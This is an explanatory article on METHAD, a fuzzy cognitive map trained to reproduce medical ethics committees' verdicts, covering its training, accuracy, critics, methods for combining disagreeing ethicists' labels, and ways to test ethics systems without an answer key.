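The entry for the parents' knowledge is the hardest to code. They know their child well, but their request may come from their own distress at watching the treatment. One coder might reasonably enter "high" and another "low". The label is 1 either way, so METHAD would learn from a "high" entry that doctors may overrule even well-informed surrogates, but from a "low" entry only that they may overrule poorly informed ones.

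### A map with 54 weighted links

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose nodes stand for concepts and whose links show how one concept influences another. It has 21 nodes and 54 links. Some nodes hold inputs, such as whether the patient is of age, and others represent broader ideas, such as autonomy. The team's ethicists advised on which nodes to include and which to connect. Training then set the strength of each link.

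Meier and colleagues preferred this design to a deep neural network, which needs far more examples and whose nodes usually have no meaning people can interpret. Logical rules like those in MedEthEx are readable, but the team thought they would handle unclear cases poorly and become long and convoluted.

*Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a common formula for updating a node:

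new value = S(current value + the sum of each linked node's value × the weight of its link)

The weights run from −1 to 1. S is an S-shaped curve that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1, usually S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve that turned the kidney survey's totals into probabilities. The program updates the nodes repeatedly until their values settle.

The following calculation reduces the leukaemia case to three influences on the output node, with invented values and weights.

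| Influence | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from chemotherapy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Side effects | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Parents' wish to stop | 1 | −0.4 | −0.40 |
| Total | | | −0.03 |

If the output node starts at 0, its next value is S(−0.03) = 0.49. It then rises to S(0.49 − 0.03) = 0.61, then to 0.64, and settles at 0.65. The influences lean very slightly towards stopping, but the final output favours continuing because each new total includes the node's own previous value. Under this formula, the output ends below 0.5 only if the total influence is below −0.5.

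Some maps leave out the node's own value, and the output here would then stay at 0.49. The description of the updating in METHAD's article fits this simpler version at least as well. Training would also find different weights under each formula, so the example doesn't establish that METHAD favours treatment. It still shows that a technical choice can affect the output as a moral judgement would, and a developer can test for this by running the map with the influences set to zero.

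The article plots how the output changes from step to step. For a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment, the curve rises sharply at first, which Meier and colleagues explain by the enormous medical benefits, and then falls as the refusal takes effect. A value moves only one link per step, so an influence with a shorter path to the output reaches it earlier. The order of the rise and fall therefore reflects how the map's links are arranged, not which consideration matters more, even though the curve resembles someone thinking the case over.

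METHAD's builders found the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) describes a well-known version, which for a map like METHAD would work as follows:

1. Create 100 random sets of 54 weights.
2. Run the training cases through each set and measure how close the outputs come to the labels.
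3. Select sets for the next generation, with a better chance for those that came closer.
4. Combine the selected sets, for example by taking 30 weights from one and 24 from another, and change a few weights at random.
5. Repeat, for at most 100,000 generations, and keep the best set.

METHAD's search stopped once it reached a performance threshold or no longer improved. Because the search involves chance, two runs can end with different weights that fit the labels about equally well. The team trained ten models on each training set to get a steadier estimate of performance. Anyone who inspects the weights to learn how committees value autonomy should also compare several runs, since a weight that changes from run to run is weak evidence of their values.

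### Results on 69 cases

The team trained METHAD on two thirds of the 69 cases, tested it on the other third, and did this three times with different splits. Each split contained the same mix of case types. An output of 0.5 or more counted as approval of the treatment and anything lower as rejection.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
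| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Request or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawal of treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

On average, outputs differed from the labels by 0.11 in training and 0.23 in the test. An output of 0.45 for a label of 0.6 counts as a disagreement although the two are close, while an output of 0.55 for a label of 1 counts as agreement.

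The gap between 92% and 75% is not surprising. The search had 46 original training cases (two thirds of the 69), fewer than the number of weights it had to set, so it could fit peculiarities of individual cases that don't recur in the test set.

The 75% is uncertain. If the 69 cases were a random sample, the standard error would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 69), or about 0.052. The 95% confidence interval would extend 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 65% to 85%. The figure for real hospital cases could fall outside that range, because casebook editors don't choose cases at random.

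The figures for single types are much less certain. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives intervals of about 64% to 99% for refusals and 30% to 84% for futile treatment. These overlap, so METHAD may not be better at refusals than at futile treatment. The 27% for mental health means the models matched, on average, less than one label in three cases. The woman on the ventilator would probably count as a futile treatment case, and the interval for that type includes the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

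The article doesn't report how many labels favoured treatment, so it is also unclear how much METHAD improves on always giving the more common answer. METHAD would be 15 percentage points better if 60% of the labels favoured treatment, but no better if 75% did. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, recalls that patient autonomy pointed towards treatment in the vast majority of training cases, which suggests that the labels may have been lopsided.

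The comparison also matters within each type of case. If nearly all 11 refusal cases had the label "do not treat", a program that always gave that answer could match METHAD's 92%.

### The error over competent refusals

During development, METHAD repeatedly gave wrong advice about competent patients who refused very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its outputs were between 0.3 and 0.6 higher than the labels. For a case labeled 0.1, for example, the output would have been between 0.4 and 0.7, and many outputs in that range would have counted as advice to treat the patient against their will.

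The cause was the mix of training cases. In most of them, the patient wanted a treatment that had large benefits and few risks, so the labels favoured it. Refusals were too rare to teach METHAD that a competent patient's "no" outweighs the benefits.

The form of the model may have made this harder. A fuzzy cognitive map adds up influences, but a patient's refusal should work like a veto if the patient has capacity and count for less otherwise. The effect of one input therefore depends on another. A map can approximate this with intermediate nodes, but finding the right weights requires enough examples.

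The team repaired the fault by adding variants of existing cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. It had already been using variants to enlarge the dataset. Each of those changed one value and kept the rest, so that training could isolate that value's effect. An invented example shows the method:

| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in life expectancy | Very large | Very large |
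| Risk | Very low | Very low |
| Patient's preference | Refuse | Refuse |
| Capacity to decide | None | Full |
| Label | 1 | 0 |

The rows differ only in capacity, so only capacity can explain the change of label. But a casebook has no solution for a patient the developers invented, so they have to supply the label themselves. Each variant therefore makes the dataset depend more on their own views.

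Variants can also inflate test results. If the original is in the training set and a variant with the same label is in the test set, the model has already seen nearly the whole test case. Developers can prevent this by keeping all versions of a case in the same set. Meier and colleagues report that they balanced the splits by type of case, but they do not say whether the 69 cases include variants or whether they kept variants together. If versions of one case ended up in both sets, the 75% is probably too high. *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), the technical companion paper, concludes that the model approximates the ethicists' answers "fairly well".

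If the team noticed the fault in test cases and then added training cases to correct it, those test cases had influenced the system and were no longer an independent check. Testing the system on new refusal cases would have shown whether the correction worked more widely.

The builders recognised the fault because a competent patient's refusal of treatment is one of the easy cases. They were already confident of the right answer, so when the output and the label differed, they had good reason to think the output was wrong. For a family that requests treatment the doctors consider futile, an output of 0.7 and a label of 0.3 might mean that the model is wrong, that the label is wrong or that both answers are defensible. Adding variants until the output dropped to 0.3 would raise METHAD's score without showing that its advice had improved.

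### Objections and replies

The project website of Meier, Hein and colleagues lists 26 groups of authors who have commented on their METHAD system. Some criticise how the team built it, and others doubt that anyone should use such a system.

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, argue that a system trained on committees' verdicts can at best equal the committees. A program that reads lung scans can outperform radiologists because its labels include cancers that the radiologists missed and later tests confirmed. No later test corrects a committee's verdict. They also raise a possible reply, that a system trained on many committees might average out the mistakes of each. As with survey majorities, that would work only if the mistakes were largely independent. A system that only equalled a committee could still help at night or in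 a hospital without one. METHAD hasn't yet been shown to equal a committee, because its test compared it with casebooks and its own ethicists.

They also consider the training cases rather obvious. It is fairly clear that doctors should operate on an unconscious adult if the surgery will probably save her life and the pain will be brief. It is much less clear whether a child should endure three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, and the trade-offs from the easy case may not apply here. IEAI's *METHAD* (2024), the funding institute's project page, describes a plan to test the prototype on "new, but similar cases", which would not show whether they do. METHAD could still help with hard cases by showing which weights lead to which answer. A committee that rejected its advice could then explain, for instance, that it gave the child's pain more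 weight than METHAD did.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues think the team dismissed surveys too quickly. They agree that the public can't judge thousands of full case histories, but suggest training a system on a very large number of judgments about simple cases. If these cases are varied, the system might learn how moral considerations interact. However, their own objection about moving from easy cases to hard ones also applies to this proposal.

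Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the inputs are subjective, so METHAD's advice may depend on who fills in the form. The leukaemia case shows that this is a serious problem, but developers can measure it. Two clinicians could code the same 30 cases separately, and the developers could check how often differences between their entries changed the recommendation. The article reports no such test.

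Coin and Dubljević also see a bias towards treatment. They point out that the output has no neutral midpoint and that the form asks about consequences twice, as benefits and as harms, but leaves out fairness. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the cut-off at 0.5 arbitrary. A hospital could easily change it, for example by treating everything between 0.4 and 0.6 as undecided. Asking about harms as well as benefits doesn't by itself favour treatment, since harms count against it. The error over refusals fits Coin and Dubljević's worry that consequences count for too much, but the shortage of refusals in the training data also explains it.

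Their alternative, the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, scores the person acting, the act and its results separately, and uses zero for missing information. They would first use it only in cases where all three scores point the same way, which is cautious but excludes most cases that a committee would discuss.

Critics objected most strongly to METHAD's omission of justice. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) call any such system unethical if it ignores justice, because unequal access to care already affects the patients it will advise on. They also want the training data to reflect the values of the patients, families and communities affected. Meier and colleagues had argued that distributive justice matters little in most individual case discussions. That may be true when a patient refuses blood, but it is doubtful when intensive-care beds are short. Adding a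 field for whether another patient needs the bed would at least let users see when METHAD's advice left out that consideration, without committing the system to a theory of justice.

Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou ask what METHAD is for. They call it a classic example of "technical sweetness", building something because it is technically attractive, and say that its builders never explained why AI was the right way to support ethical decisions. Meier and colleagues had suggested several uses, including training students and giving informal guidance in cases that wouldn't reach a committee. These uses are reasonable, but their study measured agreement with labels, not whether students or families made better decisions with METHAD's help.

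### METHAD since 2022

Meier's 2026 article still gives METHAD's accuracy on unseen cases as 75%, and says clinical use would require much closer agreement. He compares METHAD with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which appeared eight months later. A chatbot can explain its advice in words, but the explanation may not reflect how it produced the answer, and the chatbot may decline to recommend anything. METHAD always gives a definite number, and users can inspect its weights, but it offers no argument that a family could discuss. Meier would like a system that combines a precise recommendation with a justification in words. Until AI systems are more accurate, he would use both kinds for teaching and leave real decisions to people.

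Meier's main example comes from an early test of ChatGPT, in which a woman in labour refuses a caesarean section. He criticises ChatGPT for treating a refusal that endangers only the woman as equivalent to one that also endangers the baby. Newer chatbots may do better. METHAD could not distinguish the two refusals, because none of the inputs described in its article records danger to anyone except the patient. A user would have to enter the same values for both and would get the same output. Adding an input for danger to others would be easy, but the team would then need enough labelled pregnancy cases to train the new link, and its dataset has only eight cases in that whole category.

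Meier and colleagues wrote in 2022 that METHAD would need hundreds of new cases. About 290 test cases would narrow the margin of error around 75% from ten percentage points to five. To build a dataset that large, a developer would probably recruit ethicists from several institutions, and they would not always give a case the same label.

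## Combining labels when the labellers disagree

Suppose a developer sends the case of the woman on the ventilator to ten ethicists, who answer separately. Six write "continue" and four write "stop". Four of the ten also work in palliative care, which focuses on patients' comfort, and three of those four write "stop".

| | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists who also work in palliative care | 1 | 3 |
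| Other ethicists | 5 | 1 |
| All ten | 6 | 4 |

Her row in the training data has room for one label, so the developer must either combine the ten answers into one or change what the model predicts. Depending on the method, the same ten answers can produce "continue", "stop", 0.6, near-certainty or no label at all.

### Majority vote and averaging

Most developers take a majority vote, which gives the woman's case a label of 1, the same label it would have if all ten ethicists had agreed. Majority voting works well when one answer is correct and the minority made a mistake, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. But if the four dissenters disagree because they give more weight to her distress, the label leaves out their view. The loss grows over a whole dataset. If the same six people outvote the same four in every hard case, a model trained on the majority labels will learn to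 give the majority's answer every time, although the six make up only 60% of the panel.

Averaging the answers gives a soft label of 0.6, which is also the output with the smallest average squared error for a six-to-four split. For any output q, that error is:

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q² = (q − 0.6)² + 0.24

At 0.6, the squared term on the right disappears. The remaining 0.24 comes from the ethicists' disagreement, and no output can remove it.

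Because the 0.24 is the same for every output, the developer could also keep the ten answers separate and show the model one at random on each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove a matching result for cross-entropy, another common measure of error. In their test on photographs, models trained on soft labels and on random draws both had an average loss of 0.51 measured against the full spread of human labels, while models trained on majority labels had a loss of 0.73. With only five labels per photograph, random draws did slightly better than soft labels (0.56 against 0.59).

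Using a soft label means counting every rater equally and assuming that the panel resembles some larger group. Ten people are too few to establish this. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 83% for six out of ten, so most ethicists might favour stopping. The 0.6 also does not show that the palliative care specialists lean the other way.

### The ceiling on agreement

Developers often score a system by how often it matches a human rater. Disagreement between raters limits this score, just as people's changing answers limited predictions in the kidney surveys. No single yes-or-no answer about the woman can match a randomly chosen ethicist more than 60% of the time. Mixing the answers doesn't help, because a system that said "continue" at random 60% of the time would match only 52% of the time.

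For a whole dataset, the ceiling is the average of the larger share in each case. Suppose half the cases split 90 to 10 and half split 50 to 50:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

A system that scored 69% on this dataset would be close to the highest possible score. Human raters can easily score lower than that maximum. Of the 45 pairs among the ten ethicists, only 21 (47%) agree about the woman.

Majority labels hide this limit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite earlier work in which the AUC of a classifier for toxic online comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test accounted for dissenting labels. METHAD's 75% agreement is similarly hard to judge because each case has only one label, so nobody can calculate how high its score could have been.

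### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Some raters may deserve more weight than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where observers make errors and the true entry is unavailable. Their method estimates the observers' error rates and can be used to infer the true entries. For the ethicists, it could work like this:

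1. Take the majority answer in each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. For each ethicist, calculate how often she says "continue" when the guess is "continue", and how often she says it when the guess is "stop".
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that "continue" is the true answer in each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

As the formulas in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) show, step 3 multiplies together the probabilities of all the raters' answers. Suppose the six who want to continue usually vote together in other cases, and the method estimates that each of them is right 90% of the time and each of the other four 60%. If the two answers are equally common overall, the odds that "continue" is true are:

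(0.9 / 0.1)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.6)⁴ ≈ 105,000 to 1

The label becomes 0.99999, which turns a six-to-four split into near-certainty, because the calculation gives the six more weight for agreeing with one another. If the developer had recruited six people who put comfort first and four who put survival first, the same calculation would have given less weight to the people who put survival first.

This happens because the method assumes that every case has one hidden true label, which raters report with some noise, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. The assumption is reasonable if ten people are checking whether a patient's file contains an advance directive. It fails if raters disagree about values, because a consistent minority will look like careless raters.

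Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found this effect in two datasets of chatbot conversations that many people had rated as safe or unsafe. The Dawid–Skene method assigned more than 99% confidence to one answer for 92% of the conversations in one dataset and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised a truly safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli concludes that the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence, but grants that someone who believes in a single true answer could defend the result.

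A developer can look for signs of carelessness more directly. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied posts that raters had labelled either hateful or merely offensive, highlighting the words behind their choice. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. This suggests that they had read the post in the same way but disagreed about what counts as hateful. Ethicists could likewise mark the facts they relied on. The developer can then return the case to a dissenter who overlooked the woman's prognosis, but should give full weight to the dissent of one who marked the same facts as everyone else.

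### Jury learning

Instead of combining the ten answers before training, a developer can train a model to predict each ethicist separately. Such a model isn't bound by the 60% ceiling because it can give different answers for different people. Gordon and colleagues use this idea in jury learning, where the user decides whose predicted answers count:

1. The model learns from each rater's own labels, the content of the cases and facts about the rater, such as age or profession.
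2. The user specifies a jury, for example six seats for palliative care specialists and six for other ethicists.
3. The system draws many juries that fit this description and predicts every juror's answer to the new case.
4. It reports the median jury's verdict and shows how the jurors voted.

Suppose a jury of twelve is drawn from a much larger panel whose two groups divide in the same proportions as the ten ethicists. With six seats for each group, the expected number of votes to continue is 6 × 1/4 + 6 × 5/6 = 6.5, a narrow majority. Moving one seat to palliative care lowers that number to about 5.9, and the typical verdict becomes "stop". Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, so the woman's doctors could see how easily the advice would change.

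The test used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. An ordinary model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Giving the model only the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and identifying the individual raters as well reduced it to 0.61. The second improvement was larger, which is a reason not to assume that all palliative care specialists think alike. When online moderators chose their own juries, the verdict changed for 14% of the comments.

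Jury learning needs enough people in each group and enough labels from each person. Ten ethicists, for example, couldn't fill the six palliative care seats. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a less demanding approach, which models clusters of raters who tend to agree, and reports better results than either majority labels or one model per rater. Neither approach determines who should sit on the jury. A hospital manager who wanted more patients taken off ventilators could add palliative care seats until the verdicts changed. But the seats would be visible, whereas with majority vote, whoever recruited the raters makes the choice.

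### Voting rules

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its rules matter more when there are three or more options, as is usual in intensive care. Suppose the ten ethicists also rank a third option, another week of ventilation followed by reassessment.

| Number of ethicists | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Continue without a limit | One more week | Stop |
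| 3 | One more week | Continue without a limit | Stop |
| 4 | Stop | One more week | Continue without a limit |

Six of the ten still prefer continuing to stopping. But if only first choices count, "stop" wins with four votes to three for each of the others. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, "another week" wins with 13 points, against 9 for "continue" and 8 for "stop". "Another week" also beats both alternatives head-to-head, "continue" by 7 to 3 and "stop" by 6 to 4. Nobody has changed their mind, so the label depends on the voting rule and on which options the list's author included.

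Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the six rate continuing at 9 out of 10 and stopping at 4, while the other four rate continuing at 2 and stopping at 8. Continuing has the higher average (6.2 against 5.6). A max-min rule chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest, which is stopping (4 against 2).

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of rules that runs from the average to max-min as the user puts more weight on the least satisfied person. They warn that averages can give fanatics too much influence and that a score of 8 may not mean the same thing to different people. A further problem in a medical dataset is that a max-min rule protects the most dissatisfied ethicist rather than the patient, who has to live with the decision or may die because of it.

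### Leaving contested cases out

The developer could also delete the woman's row, for instance by keeping only cases where at least eight of the ten ethicists agree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) mentions an Algerian dataset on sexism that kept only comments on which all three raters agreed. MedEthEx's developers had a technical reason to avoid contested cases, because the system's rules could not fit contradictory answers.

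Deleting a case makes sense if the ethicists disagreed because the description was unclear, although rewriting the description would be better. If they understood the case and still disagreed, deletion leaves a dataset of easy cases, with the drawbacks already described. In the dataset with an agreement ceiling of 70%, deleting the evenly split cases raises the ceiling to 90% without improving the model. The model would still give the woman's doctors an answer, but its training data would include no examples of ethicists disagreeing about patients like her.

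### Experiments with disagreement

Researchers have recently compared several of these methods, mostly on short texts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three models on posts with three raters each. Kohli used pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled for whether one sentence followed from the other. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tested whether a model could find arguments with an unstated part.

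| Study and measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhumuza and colleagues: accuracy when raters agreed | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Muhumuza and colleagues: accuracy when raters disagreed | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Muhumuza and colleagues: average confidence in wrong answers on hateful-or-offensive disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Kohli: accuracy | 77% | 78% | Not tested |
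| Kohli: correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement | 0.49 | 0.64 | Not tested |
| *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*: share of implicit arguments found | 61% | 71% | Not tested |

Soft labels improved the models' uncertainty estimates more than their accuracy. Accuracy is a doubtful measure for disputed cases anyway, since it counts only one side as correct. A system that reports low confidence about the woman on the ventilator would be more useful to her doctors than one that reports high confidence in the answer six out of ten ethicists gave.

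Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects, each judged by three native speakers. Training on soft labels brought their fine-tuned models closer to the raters on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither the models trained on soft labels nor those with a separate output for each rater could reliably identify which comments were contested. In medicine, the equivalent mistake would be to express doubt about whether a competent adult may refuse surgery.

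More raters would help. In Kohli's experiment, three raters per item produced 81% of the improvement that 100 raters did in matching the spread of opinion, but only 51% of the improvement in identifying disputed items. Ten raters produced 91% and 74%, and 20 produced 94% and 89%. These figures may not carry over to medical ethics, but they suggest that three ethicists per case are too few for a system that should warn doctors about disagreement.

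Predicting individual raters' answers worked well on some datasets and poorly on others. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 15 teams predicted either the spread of labels or each rater's own answers. The top three teams derived the spread from their individual predictions. On a dataset about irony with 506 raters, the best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, barely better than always predicting the most common answer (31.6%). On a dataset whose four raters had explained their labels in writing, the best error rate was 12.4%, against 34.5% for the most common answer.

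A small, stable panel that explains its answers may therefore suit this approach better than a large crowd. However, every rater in the competition's test also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show that a system can predict a new ethicist's labels.

Replacing the ethicists with a language model looks riskier. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 set-ups on three tasks in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They found that the kind of reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers made them worse at predicting human disagreement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that language models tended to settle on one recommendation where people were divided. Training on a few human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but not always in the right cases.

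### Three forms of pluralism

These methods differ partly because developers want different things from a system that takes disagreement into account. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism, and *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) relates them to value conflicts in clinical decisions.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. For the woman, a system would describe continuing, trying another week, and stopping, with the reasons for each. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone still has to decide how large that part must be. If the threshold is too low, the system will present a fringe view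 as a serious option.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) tried this with language models. Two judges compared pairs of anonymised answers to 100 moral scenarios and mostly thought the new method reflected a wider range of values. But both judges were co-authors of the paper, and the agreement between them was low (kappa 0.38).

Steerable pluralism means answering from an outlook that the user chooses. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a language model score each possible response on several values, then pick the response closest to the user's profile. Suppose the woman's profile is 0.3 for length of life and 0.9 for comfort. If continuing scores 0.9 and 0.2 on these values, its distance from her profile is 0.92. If stopping scores 0.1 and 0.9, its distance is 0.20, so the system picks stopping. This method suits decisions that should follow the patient's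 values, if somebody knows what they are.

Averaging can hide disagreement. Adams and colleagues built one of their tests from three raters' judgments and let conflicting ones cancel out. If one rater thought a response upheld fairness, another thought it violated fairness and a third was neutral, the response scored 0.5, the same as one that had nothing to do with fairness.

Distributional pluralism means matching the spread of answers in a population. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) measures this by asking a model about a dilemma as many times as there are human judgments of it. If the model answered "continue" nine times out of ten for the woman, the gap from the ethicists' 60% would be 30 percentage points. Training a chatbot to be helpful can widen such gaps. For one model Sorensen and colleagues tested, the distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after this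 training, where 0 means identical.

A system that perfectly matched the spread of opinion could still be bad for patients. If it recommended continuing ventilation to six out of every ten doctors who asked about identical patients, which patients stayed on the ventilator would depend on chance. A hospital should therefore show doctors how opinion is split rather than give them one answer drawn at random from that split. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) also asks which population the system should match, and warns that copying existing opinion may reproduce inequalities. For example, if few disabled people serve on ethics panels, a system that accurately copies the panels' opinions will underrepresent disabled people too.

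### What "60% would continue" tells a clinician

This output is the share of ethicists who chose "continue", but a doctor could easily misread it as a 60% chance that continuing is right. Suppose that one answer is right, both are equally likely beforehand, and each ethicist is independently right with probability p. After a six-to-four vote, the probability that "continue" is right is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), because four votes on each side cancel out and two remain. With 100 ethicists and the same 60% share, 20 votes remain, so the exponents in the formula become 20.

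| Each ethicist is right | "Continue" is right after a 6–4 vote | "Continue" is right after a 60–40 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 31% | 0.03% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of the time | 69% | 99.97% |
| 80% of the time | 94% | More than 99.99% |

An opinion held by the same share of ethicists can therefore have almost any probability of being right. When 60% of ten ethicists hold an opinion, it has a 60% probability of being right only if each ethicist is right about 55% of the time, and nobody can check that independently. If continuing and stopping are both defensible, there is no single right answer for the probability to refer to. Unlike the 5% chance of waking, which is an estimate about the woman, the 60% describes how the ethicists' opinions divide.

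Gordon and colleagues ask how a practitioner should act on a prediction that 60% of raters would choose one label. They argue that people who must decide usually need to know who disagrees and why. The woman's doctors could do little with the number alone. If they also knew that six ethicists would continue because only one neurologist has estimated her chance of waking, and that four would stop because of her distress, they would have reasons to get a second opinion and to check whether better pain relief is possible.

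The share can also indicate how much discussion a case needs. If 98% of a large panel would respect a patient's refusal, doctors who plan to override it should stop and explain why. A share near 60% for continuing is a reason to call the ethics committee. When ethicists are this divided, their votes are also a weak reason to override anything the son can report about what his mother would have wanted. A hospital that treated every share above 50% as "continue" would be back to majority vote and would lose the information about disagreement that the developer preserved.

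## Testing an ethics system without an answer key

If an ethics system is reported to be 80% accurate, that means only that it agreed with whoever labeled the test cases 80% of the time, because nobody can check those labels independently. The score can depend heavily on who the labelers are. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 25 American physicians each answered the same 50 ethical dilemmas, and pairs of them agreed on 38% to 82% of the cases. A system that copied one physician perfectly would score 100% against that physician's answers but could score as little as 38% against a colleague's.

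Developers can find many faults without knowing the right answers. They can ask raters who did not label the training data to answer the test cases, then compare how closely the system agrees with these raters to how closely the raters agree with one another. They can check that the advice stays the same when a case is reworded and changes when a fact that should affect it changes. They can also read the system's reasons and, once a hospital uses it, record overrides and appeals.

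### Language models that need no labelled cases

METHAD's builders had to collect and label cases before it could advise anyone, but a general-purpose language model will advise on the woman on the ventilator as soon as a doctor types in her story. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a 2023 pilot study in which researchers showed GPT-4 one reply by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". People with experience of ethical decisions then compared the usefulness of GPT-4's advice and Appiah's on 20 dilemmas from the column. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026) that recent studies have found that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to the column's.

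Nobody had to label clinical cases to train such a model, but the lack of correct answers becomes a problem again when someone tests it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that most tests check whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. Testers therefore have to choose what counts as a correct answer, just as developers of a training set do.

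Written rules can supply an answer key if the aim is to test compliance. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested eight models on 986 questions derived from 168 articles of Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics, and concluded that the models were unsafe for unsupervised counselling. Such a key applies in only one jurisdiction, as does a label taken from a court ruling.

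### A score below chance

A multiple-choice test looks more objective because every question has one keyed answer. In *CardioBench*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 215 five-option ethics questions about heart patients. The models averaged 17.34%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, with individual scores from 15.35% to 20.47%.

On a test of this length, random guessing would usually score between about 15% and 25%, and all seven models fall in that range. The models might be unable to answer questions about the ethics of heart care, but a shuffled answer key could also explain the scores. If a processing error had made the keyed letters unrelated to the questions, every model would score about 20%, however good its advice was.

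Li and colleagues offer several explanations: difficult scenarios, ambiguous options, mistakes in the answer key or in the order of the options, errors in converting the models' answers to letters, and faulty reasoning. They had only total scores, so they could not tell which explanation was correct. They call for an expert audit of each question, which the models' individual answers would help with. If six of the seven models chose the same option and the key marked it wrong, a reviewer should check whether the key is wrong or the models share a mistake. If their answers were scattered, the question might be ambiguous.

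Sixteen cardiology physicians prepared the dataset, and two senior cardiologists checked that each ethics question had a single best answer. But it is easier to approve an answer already in the key than to reach it unaided. A quick test would be to have other cardiologists answer the questions without the key. If they also scored about 20%, the models should not be blamed for their low scores.

Answer keys outside cardiology can also be doubtful. In *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), people who reviewed 12 questions from an ethics test thought the keyed answer was ambiguous or wrong 43% of the time.

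### VALUEPRISM: 50 dilemmas without a key

Payal Chandak and colleagues built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 cases with a method for estimating how a person or a model weighs the four principles. The cases have no answer key, and each offers two recommendations that a doctor could reasonably make. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain and depends on a ventilator. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, several clinicians think the procedures and sedation are disproportionate, and the law permits either course. The respondent must choose between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube.

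GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, starting from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, for instance because the answer depended on medical evidence or because the patient's capacity settled the question. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept.

The 25 physicians who then answered the cases often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.244. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had more than 70% support. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, so other doctors might answer differently.

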